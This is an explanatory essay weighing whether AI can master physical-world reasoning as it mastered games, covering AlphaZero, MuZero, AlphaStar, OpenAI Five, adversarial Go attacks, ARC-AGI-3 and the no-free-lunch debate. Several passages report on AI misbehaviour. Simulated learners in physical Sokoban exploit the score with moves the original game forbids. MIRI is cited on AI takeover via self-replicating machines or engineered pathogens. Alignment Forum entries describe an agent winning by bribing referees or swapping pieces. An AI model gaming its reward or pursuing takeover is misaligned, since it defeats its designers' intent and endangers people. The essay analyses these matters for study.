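# Whether AI can master general-purpose reasoning about the physical world as it mastered games

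## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems play chess, Go and many video games better than any human. Researchers do not yet know whether they can also master the physical world. This would mean predicting how objects behave, handling them, and doing the work of scientists and engineers, all at least as well as people do. Some researchers expect AI to succeed, arguing that the world, like a game, has regularities a machine can learn. Others think the world is too large, unpredictable or changeable for success at games to be much of a guide.

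### The argument from games

The case that AI will master general-purpose reasoning about the physical world starts from its past progress. In early 2021 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recalled what people had said fifteen years earlier. They had thought human-level AI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, or write simple programs. By 2021 computers could do basically all of these things. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger quotes the remark in his 2023 MIRI essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* and gives Go as an example. Go programs, including AlphaGo, went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year. Bensinger calls the example unrepresentative, but he expects an AI that can do science in general to far surpass human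 scientists in much the same way.

He has reasons beyond extrapolation from board games, which would be weak evidence on its own. Human brains did not evolve to do science. People can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, and scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Engineers can optimise a machine for mathematics directly, and they can give software more computing power, which they cannot do for a human brain. Any one of these advantages might carry a machine past human scientists, so a machine would stay at human level for long only if all of them failed to help.

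MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, as saying, "The world is a larger chess board."

Bensinger concedes that AlphaGo considers only sequences of Go positions, and that reasoning about the physical universe means solving at least some problems that are "different in kind". A program can represent a Go position completely but cannot simulate the physical world in full detail, so a reasoner has to choose which parts of the world to model and how coarsely. It also has to choose well across an enormous variety of problems, while a Go program can rely on rules of thumb about Go. Bensinger leaves open whether programmers, the training process, or the AI itself will solve these problems.

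This concession splits the argument into two claims. The first is that machines will come to reason about the physical world in general. The second is that once they can, they will not stop at human level. AlphaGo is evidence for the second claim but hardly any for the first, since it never faced the problems that Bensinger says are different in kind. For the first claim he relies on the human brain, which can do astrophysics although evolution never selected anyone for it. (Whether human intelligence is really general is disputed.) The brain proves that some physical mechanism can reason this way, but it doesn't show whether or when present methods will find another.

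Even the claim that AI does not stop at human level is easy to overstate. Chess is a counterexample to MIRI's claim that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. Programs played passable amateur chess in the 1960s, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. A similar delay of about thirty years would be a long time in a skill such as surgery.

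Bensinger sets his threshold at "STEM-level" AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), meaning a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Such a system might still know little physics, like a bright person who never studied it. He expects people to automate two abilities only after they have crossed this threshold, if ever. One is performing open-heart surgery, with a high success rate, in an ordinary, messy operating room. The other is matching smart humans across all the scientific work of a single hard science. He suspects that somebody could in principle build a narrow system for either job, but he expects general reasoners to come first. The record in games does little to support or undermine that forecast.

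### What hangs on the answer

An AI that reasons very well about text and software but poorly about physical objects would change the world less, or at least more slowly, than one that reasons well about both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately. The distinction is useful here because much of the work of improving AI happens inside computers, while new technology has to function outside them and people or machines have to build and run factories. If machines fall short in the physical world, AI research could advance much faster than technology and industry, which would still depend on human labor.

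Estimates of the danger from AI also depend on the answer. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon, and many of the takeover scenarios they find plausible involve self-replicating machines or engineered organisms. A person or an AI would have to design these, and the designs would have to work. MIRI grants that physical testing slows progress. A civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times quicker. But MIRI argues that good thinkers need fewer tests. Designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real trial is so expensive. In its view, a fast mind could treat every project that way and favour very small machinery, on which experiments finish sooner.

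How reassuring or alarming that reply should be depends on how much of nature a machine can predict without trying it out. Where it can't predict the result, it has to run a test and wait for the test to finish.

### Three abilities under one name

"Physical reasoning" can mean intuitive physics, bodily action, or science and engineering, and people who disagree about the future of AI are sometimes talking about different ones.

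Intuitive physics is the everyday sense of what objects will do, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall and spilled milk will spread. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, ask whether a glass cup will break if you drop it, and point out that an easy "yes" assumes gravity, a hard floor rather than a bed, and ordinary rather than shatterproof glass. Bodily action means using a particular body, with its own strength and grip, to do something to particular objects. Science and engineering cover the deliberate work of finding out how things behave and building things that behave as intended, often far outside everyday experience. A person can have one of these abilities without another, since a brilliant physicist can be clumsy and a toddler can stack blocks without knowing any equations.

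Tan and Jaiswal treat bodily action as part of reasoning, and reject definitions of intelligence that cover learning, planning and abstract thought but not motor control. To plan a route through a building, they argue, a system must know which routes its body can take, which depends on the headroom and on how much weight the floor will bear. A child-sized robot and a truck-sized one would therefore pursue the same goal differently. In their view, decades of classical AI research showed that leaving out such details removes the hard part of the problem.

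I would draw a narrower conclusion, that a planner needs knowledge about bodies. It may not need a body to get that knowledge, since architects plan for forklifts without having a forklift's body.

The distinction matters for the forecasts because automating manual work depends mostly on bodily action, supported by intuitive physics, while the dangers that worry MIRI depend more on science and engineering. Slow progress in household robots would therefore not be very reassuring on its own, since a machine might be able to design a pathogen without being able to load a dishwasher. However, most experimental science requires manual work at some point, and a machine that couldn't do it would need people to.

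### Bounded in what sense?

People say that chess is a bounded domain and the world is not. "Bounded" has at least three meanings, and the argument from games has to be assessed differently for each.

Chess is a finite, structured and closed domain. A domain is finite if it has a limited number of distinguishable states, structured if regularities let a learner predict cases it has never seen, and closed if new kinds of situation and task do not keep appearing in it.

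A cutlery drawer with thirty pieces in five compartments is finite on any given day. If all that matters is which piece lies in which compartment, it has 5^30 possible arrangements, or about 10^21. The drawer is also structured, so anyone who has seen where the forks go can put away an unfamiliar fork. But it is not closed, because no list drawn up in advance covers everything it will have to hold or everything its owners will want done with it. They might buy a garlic press next month, or have to move the sharp knives to a high shelf when a grandchild comes to stay.

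Size is therefore a poor guide to how open a domain is. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions. Its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search out all the best strategies, and its known mechanics do not let us easily set absolute limits on what could happen or what a player could achieve. The entry ranks tic-tac-toe played in the real world as richer than Go treated as pure logic. From least to most rich, its spectrum runs through logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

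The companion entry *real is rich* explains why, using the example of a chess match between physical players. A player can win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, or swapping the pieces while nobody is looking, though none of these is a move in chess.

Both entries come from work on keeping powerful AI under control and are deliberately cautious. They concern what humans can safely rule out, not what a machine can learn. An open domain is harder to practise for, because practice covers only what has come up so far, so mastery may take longer. But mastery may also be worth more, because an open domain gives a strong player more ways to win. MIRI makes this last point when it argues that outmanoeuvring a much smarter adversary is far harder in life than in chess.

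Roboticists tend to encounter openness as a practical problem. Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the gap between humans and the best robots widens as more unexpected events become possible, so one can measure it along a scale of "how open the world is".

David Silver, who helped to build the game-playing system AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), see a similar difficulty. In a passage that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes, they write that earlier agents did not cross from simulation, with its "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", to reality. They are not pessimistic about making that crossing. Silver wants machines to learn from their own experience, and Physics World describes a lecture at which he showed a sped-up video of a baby picking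 up toys, turning them over and putting them down. But according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the two men date the start of this new era to AlphaProof, which learned mathematics by continual interaction with a formal proving system. That system checks proofs about as exactly as the rules of chess decide a game, whereas a baby playing with toys has no such check.

### How good is good enough?

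Mastery means performing reliably at or above a stated human level across the whole domain, not only on selected tasks. The human level might be that of an ordinary adult or an expert, or the machine might have to beat every human alive. Researchers often use percentiles instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out a scale that counts a system as competent from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert from the 90th and virtuoso from the 99th. It lists AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue as narrow systems at the virtuoso level.

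Percentiles of human performance are an awkward measure for housework, because nearly every adult is skilled at clearing a table and even the median is close to flawless. A robot that handled each item safely 99% of the time might look good in a table of results. But with ten items to clear after each of three daily meals, it would drop or spill something about every three days, and most households would return it. Percentiles are also awkward for surgery, where matching an ordinary adult is useless and a robot would have to be at least as good as an expert.

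The argument from games is about performance beyond any human's, but many of the economic consequences would require much less. A robot that did housework as dependably as an ordinary adult, for less money, would change a great deal. Bensinger's STEM-level threshold falls in between, at the level of capable scientists. Tan and Jaiswal care less about the level of performance than about where it is tested. They believe most discerning researchers would not call a robot "general" until it had passed extensive testing in live, uncontrolled conditions over an extended period.

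### Clearing a kitchen table

The field's technical terms are easiest to learn through a single example. Suppose a household robot has to clear the kitchen table after breakfast.

The state is everything about the table and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including where each plate is, how full the milk jug is, and whether jam has stuck a knife to the cloth. The robot has only observations, which are camera images, the angles of its own joints, and perhaps the pressure on its fingers. These leave out part of the state, which is called partial observability. For example, a glass may be hidden behind the cereal box, and a full mug looks like an empty one from the side. An action is a command to the motors, and the transition is the change in state that follows, such as a plate rising from the table or slipping back onto it. The reward is a number that scores the result, say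 one point for every item in its proper place and minus ten for a breakage.

Researchers write a problem of this sort as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of seven things:

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Ω the set of possible observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the reward. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next.

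A policy is the function that turns what the robot has observed into what it does next. Since one camera image may hide the glass, a good policy uses the whole history h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), and one writes it π(a_t | h_t). Learning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

A world model is a learned estimate of what will happen next, usually given an action. In symbols, it approximates P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t). The robot can use one to compare plans before it moves, by predicting what the camera would show if the arm reached straight for the glass and what it would show if the arm moved the cereal box first. A robot can also go directly from observations to actions without a world model, as people seem to do with a familiar light switch. Either way, it has little time. Tan and Jaiswal list "real-time" and "non-repeatable" among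 the properties that set the real world apart from games and simulations. When a jug of milk is tipping, for example, the robot has to act before the milk spills and can't go back and try again.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, the robot might practise in laboratory kitchens with white plates on wooden tables, then work in a home with a glass table and a cat. The histories it encounters there come from a different distribution, so a policy that scored well in the laboratory may do badly. More practice can shrink the difference, and in a closed domain enough practice might nearly remove it.

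The reward raises a different problem. This table also holds a half-drunk cup of coffee and an unfinished jigsaw, and a "clear table" may or may not mean one without the jigsaw. The family may know which they mean or may disagree, but somebody has to put the answer into R before J(π) measures anything they care about. The sets S and A raise the same difficulty, because writing them down treats the domain as closed. Letting S contain every possible state of the universe keeps the notation correct but makes it impossible to compute with.

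## How AI mastered games, and what made that possible

In chess, unlike in everyday physical tasks, a programmer can write down the states, actions, transitions and reward exactly. In 2017 DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules, without examples of human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

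### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which gives a quick estimate of any position, with a search that looks ahead. The network is a function with adjustable parameters θ:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

For a board position s, AlphaZero's neural network returns a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the result (v), which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In chess, p covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program uses the rules to set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

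To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average value of every move that led there.

The simulations favour moves that have done well so far, that the network considers likely, and that the program has seldom tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write out the formula for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which uses a similar search. At each position s, the program picks the move a with the highest

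Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · C · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N is how many times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. C grows slowly with that total but stays between 1.25 and 1.3 in a search of 800 simulations.

Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. It has tried a capture 80 times, with an average value of 0.55, and the network gave the capture a probability of 0.5. It has tried a quiet pawn move nine times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. With their bonuses added, the capture scores about 0.63 and the pawn move about 0.75, so the search tries the pawn move next although its average is lower. If the pawn move keeps doing no better than the capture, its bonus shrinks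 as the search tries it more, and the search goes back to the capture.

The final counts, turned into probabilities, form a distribution π over moves. This is usually a better guide than the network's first guess p, because it includes the results of looking ahead. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends and the rules give the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

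l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result, the second for giving low probability to moves that the search ranked highly, and the third for having large parameters. The network thus learns to predict, without searching, the moves that the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from better predictions and so finds better moves. These become the next training targets, so no human has to label moves as good or bad.

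AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games for each training run and 64 newer ones to train the network. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, 28 times and drew the other 72 games, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

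*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 in chess and 10^71 in shogi. If a chess game lasts about 80 moves, AlphaZero ran fewer than 10^13 simulations while training on chess, so it can have seen only a tiny fraction of the positions. It could play well from positions it had not seen only because chess has structure. Shogi has about 10^24 times as many positions as chess, yet AlphaZero trained on it for only twelve hours. The finite size of these games therefore explains little of AlphaZero's success.

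DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate network each time, so the network that had learned chess could not play shogi.

### Planning with learned rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to determine the position after each move, the legal moves, and whether the game was over. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, replaced all three uses with a learned model made of three functions:

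s⁰ = h(o_1, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns past observations, such as images of the screen, into an internal state. For each action tried in the search, g predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. From that state, f predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the internal state doesn't have to match the real board or contain enough detail to redraw it. It can leave out a flickering background that has no effect on the score.

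MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. It also played 57 Atari games, and its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, after subtracting the score for random play from both. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience trained on only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still about seven times the human score.

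The learned model had limits. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given far more time per move than in training, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. MuZero also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

MuZero searched for moves without using the games' rules, but it practised in the actual games, where software applied those rules perfectly millions of times. The equivalent for a robot would be learning to predict its surroundings by acting in them in real time.

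### Hidden information and real time

In board games, players take turns and see everything. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, present the strategy game StarCraft II as a harder class of problem, partly because players act at the same time and see only part of the map. A player may also have to control hundreds of units, and may wait thousands of steps to find out whether a strategy worked.

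DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human players and then practised in a league of AI agents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the league contained "main agents", which trained to become strong, and "exploiters", which trained to find other agents' weaknesses. The designers wanted to prevent cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent learns to beat its latest opponent but forgets how to beat an earlier one.

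AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human StarCraft II players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). Its training league ran for 14 days with 16 AI chips per agent, and each agent gained up to 200 years of playing experience. AlphaStar played without searching ahead, but it reached Grandmaster, the top rank, only when its training began with human demonstrations.

OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each can only partly see. Its system, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training, which used 180 days of computing spread over ten months and roughly 7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations.

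The game was also somewhat easier than the one humans play. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and its programmers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. They wrote fixed instructions for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. The system received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game instead of images of the screen, because drawing every frame would have required many times more computation.

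Dota 2 also changed during training, as its publisher released new versions and OpenAI's engineers added parts of the game they had left out. Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so the engineers developed "surgery", techniques for fitting an old network to the new game without losing its skill. They used it more than twenty times, and they moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions.

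### The five conditions

AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead, while AlphaStar and OpenAI Five do not. Of the four, only AlphaStar needed human examples. But all four faced problems with exact rules, an automatic score, practice that was easy to repeat, a small fixed interface, and a closed, unchanging set of situations. Dota 2 met some of these conditions less fully than chess, and physical tasks at a kitchen table meet them even less.

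| Condition | AlphaZero in chess | OpenAI Five in Dota 2 | A robot clearing a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Complete and available to the search | Complete, in the game's own software | Physical laws, but no exact simulation of this table |
| Automatic score | Win, draw or loss | Win or loss, plus points for progress | A person or a sensor has to judge the result |
| Cheap repeatable practice | 44 million games in nine hours | Many copies of the game at once | One table at a time, with real plates |
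| Small fixed interface | The board and a list of moves | About 16,000 numbers in, one listed action out | Camera images, touch and continuous motor commands |
| Closed, unchanging situations | The same game every time | 17 heroes, with occasional new versions | New objects, guests and wishes |

Exact rules matter for both search and practice. MuZero showed that search can work with a learned model instead, though it works less well where that model is inaccurate. But all four systems practised in software that applied the rules without error. A robot that practises in an inexact simulation can learn habits that work only in that simulation.

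An automatic score is of little use if the learner almost never scores. OpenAI Five's designers rewarded it for winning, but also for smaller achievements, such as collecting resources, which they chose using their knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues found these extra rewards important for successful training. Someone teaching a robot to clear tables could likewise reward it for grasping a glass, but would then have to make sure it didn't learn to keep holding the glass instead of clearing it away.

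The practice condition is the easiest to quantify. If a robot took ten minutes to clear a table, 44 million attempts would take about 840 years. A thousand robots could do it in ten months if people reset the tables and replaced any broken plates. Robots may need far fewer attempts if they start with useful knowledge, and simulation can supply some of the practice, as it has for physical sports.

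A domain that isn't closed can change, so a system has to keep learning after its first success. OpenAI managed this for Dota 2, where changes were occasional and engineers knew what had changed. In a household, a system would have to adapt to changes that no one had documented.

### Board games with a robot arm

In *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a learner loses the small, fixed interface of a game. They put tic-tac-toe, Go on a 7×7 board, and Sokoban inside a physics simulator. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck in a corner. In the board games, the learner had to control a robot arm to touch the right square, and in Sokoban it had to roll a ball against the boxes.

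The researchers compared three kinds of learner. The first received little help beyond its sensors. The second also received suggested next positions, chosen at random from the legal ones, and a reward for reaching them. The third received suggestions from a program that was already expert at the abstract game.

| Game | Learner without suggestions | Learner with an expert's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
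| Tic-tac-toe | About 1 million games to play convincingly | About one fifth as many |
| Sokoban, largest puzzles | About half solved | About 90% solved |
| 7×7 Go | No progress after billions of steps | About 60% wins after 4 million games |

Even the tic-tac-toe result is poor, because at five seconds a game, a million games would take a real robot arm 58 days without a break. In Go, the learner without suggestions won only about one game in a thousand, so it had few wins to learn from. The learner with an expert's suggestions needed about as many games to win 60% of the time against a modest opponent as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, needed to reach professional level on the full 19×19 board.

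Sokoban gives a fairer comparison than AlphaGo Zero, which searched ahead and played against itself, while the robot-arm learners did neither. Learners that, like the robot-arm learners, did not plan with a model had solved over 90% of the hardest puzzles in ordinary Sokoban, and Mirza and colleagues note that rolling the ball from square to square is not particularly difficult. Each half of the task was therefore manageable on its own, but the learners struggled with the combination.

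Physical Sokoban also allowed moves that the original game forbids. Some learners pulled a box out of a corner by rubbing against its side, and others pushed several boxes at once. The score counted only boxes on targets, so it rewarded these moves too. When the researchers put pegs in the floor to block such moves, the puzzles became harder, and no learner solved more than half of the largest ones.

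These results come from simulations with learners from 2020 that started from scratch, so they are weak evidence about what later robots can do. But they show that being good at an abstract game doesn't necessarily make a system good at the physical version, even when the strategy is the same.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Superhuman play may not amount to mastery. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it ran at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

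The attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo that had trained specifically against the attack and found that the core weakness remained.

Go is a closed game with exact rules, so KataGo could in principle have met any of these positions in practice. But self-play produces mainly the positions that good players reach, and a deliberately strange opponent can steer the game elsewhere. AlphaStar's exploiters addressed this kind of problem by making strange opponents part of the training. OpenAI tested for it by letting the public play OpenAI Five over four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found a way to beat it at least once, for 42 losses in all. (Humans had abandoned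 3,140 of the games that it won.)

If mastery has to be reliable across the whole domain, a Go program that a person can consistently beat has not mastered Go, even if it easily defeats champions who play normally. A machine in the physical world has fewer opponents looking for its weaknesses than a Go program does, but it can still meet unusual situations by chance, and a driver or a burglar might well try to exploit it.

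### Games never seen before

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises a paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, argues that AI cannot pick up a new video game in an afternoon, as an experienced player can. Systems that learn by trial and error become so closely fitted to one game that changing its colours can make them fail. Planners such as AlphaZero need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones often depend on software that people wrote for that game. Togelius and colleagues propose that a general game-playing AI should learn a new game about as fast as a skilled human, perhaps in tens of hours. They think an AI that can't do this is unlikely to cope with the real world.

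ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests part of this ability with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine what it has learned in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, while 55 "semi-private" and 55 private ones are not generally available, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

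*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score on how many actions the player needs. If a typical human finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped at 115%. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore gets 1%. Humans can solve all of the games. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

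*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system, a small trial-and-error learner, scored 12.58% in a July 2025 preview of the benchmark. The preview used a different, smaller set of games, so this score is not comparable with later ones. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was about 0.5%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both tests used the semi-private games but had different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember.

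ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Games can run to hundreds of steps, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the same rules again.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
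|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the standard harness at maximum effort. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

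Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since it gives them all the same memory. The adapter result is a better measure of what the technology can do, because a user would also have the provider's memory features. Later systems can hardly improve on 99.9%, so further progress on these games would have to come on the standard harness or through lower costs. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

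Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run on the adapter at maximum effort. Leading models tended to play about as efficiently as humans once they had worked out the rules, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted. In a separate test with programming tools, it built small models of the games and checked their predictions against what happened.

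These results contradict the broad claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar games. The objection about game-specific software does not apply to the adapter, which manages memory the same way for every game. The claim may still hold for long, real-time video games, which ARC-AGI-3 does not include. The results also compare AI with ordinary members of the public, not expert players.

Astra worked out rules and goals that nobody had told it, without millions of practice games on each new puzzle. In that respect it came closer than AlphaZero to doing what a robot has to do in an unfamiliar kitchen. But ARC-AGI-3 keeps much of what made the older games learnable. The interface is a small grid, and ARC Prize itself cautions that the mechanics are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. It also cautions that the benchmark does not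 represent the complexity of the real world. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score also ignores thinking time. A model can deliberate as long as it likes between moves, because the game does not advance until it acts.

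## Whether nature is regular enough to learn

The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games made sure that people could work out the rules. Nobody made sure that the physical world could be learned, and a learner can predict an unfamiliar case only if it resembles familiar ones in some way. Some researchers also cite a theorem from the 1990s that they believe rules out a general learner.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

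Suppose a robot must predict which of ten objects will break when dropped on a stone floor. It has dropped eight, and only a teacup and a wooden spoon are left. There are four possible outcomes: both break, only the cup breaks, only the spoon breaks, or neither does. If the robot predicts that only the cup will break, it gets both objects right in one case, one object right in two cases, and neither right in one. Across the four cases, it averages one right out of two. Every other prediction has the same average, including that only the spoon will break.

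The eight earlier drops don't help, because the average counts all four outcomes equally no matter how the earlier objects behaved. David Wolpert, a theorist of machine learning, proved the general result in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state it for problems with two possible answers. Averaged over all such problems, every learner is right about 50% of the examples it has not seen. In symbols, if m cases remain unseen, there are 2^m ways f to label them, and for any learner L

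(1/2^m) Σ_f accuracy(L, f) = 1/2

This is a "no-free-lunch" theorem because a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. A related theorem concerns single problems instead of averages. For every learner, there is some problem that it will probably do badly on but that another learner would get completely right.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, a software engineer who later devised the first ARC puzzles, wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves it. In his view, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than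 a few days.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point is that nobody faces problems drawn at random from all the possible ones. He gives the example of a coin that may be biased. Suppose every degree of bias is equally likely at first, and the coin has then come up heads M times and tails N times. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

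(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about two thirds. It would adapt just as well to a coin that favoured tails. But a learner that treats all sequences of flips as equally likely, as the no-free-lunch average does, never learns anything. After a thousand heads in a row, it still puts the chance of another at 50%.

In a world with patterns, some predictors are therefore more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only a coin with that bias, while Laplace's rule suits a coin with any fixed bias. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, but a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. Yudkowsky adds that the more general predictors do only slightly worse if the flips turn out to be random. His most general example is Solomonoff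 induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Chollet's essay had "profoundly annoyed" him, and he called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem.

Yudkowsky's reply defeats Chollet's use of the theorem. In most of the possible worlds the theorem averages over, teacups break or bounce at random, and a robot only has to work in this one. But the reply does not show that this world is easy to learn. A short program and a key can produce an encrypted message that looks like noise to anyone without the key. The message has a compact description, so it is orderly in Yudkowsky's sense, but no practical learner could predict it. A robot needs patterns it can find with the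 data and computing power it has.

Chollet was also right that a learner has to suit its world. Yudkowsky agrees, and says a human would stop working in a universe where the charge of one electron had nothing to do with the charge of the last. They disagree about how many different situations share patterns that a single learner can use. Yudkowsky points out that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. But people managed it only with spacesuits and years of engineering, so it is better evidence that human science is general than that human reflexes are.

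### How much order real data contain

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the data people want to learn from resemble the random problems in the theorem. They measured order by how much the data could be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Very few strings are compressible, and at most about one in 500,000 can be produced by a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

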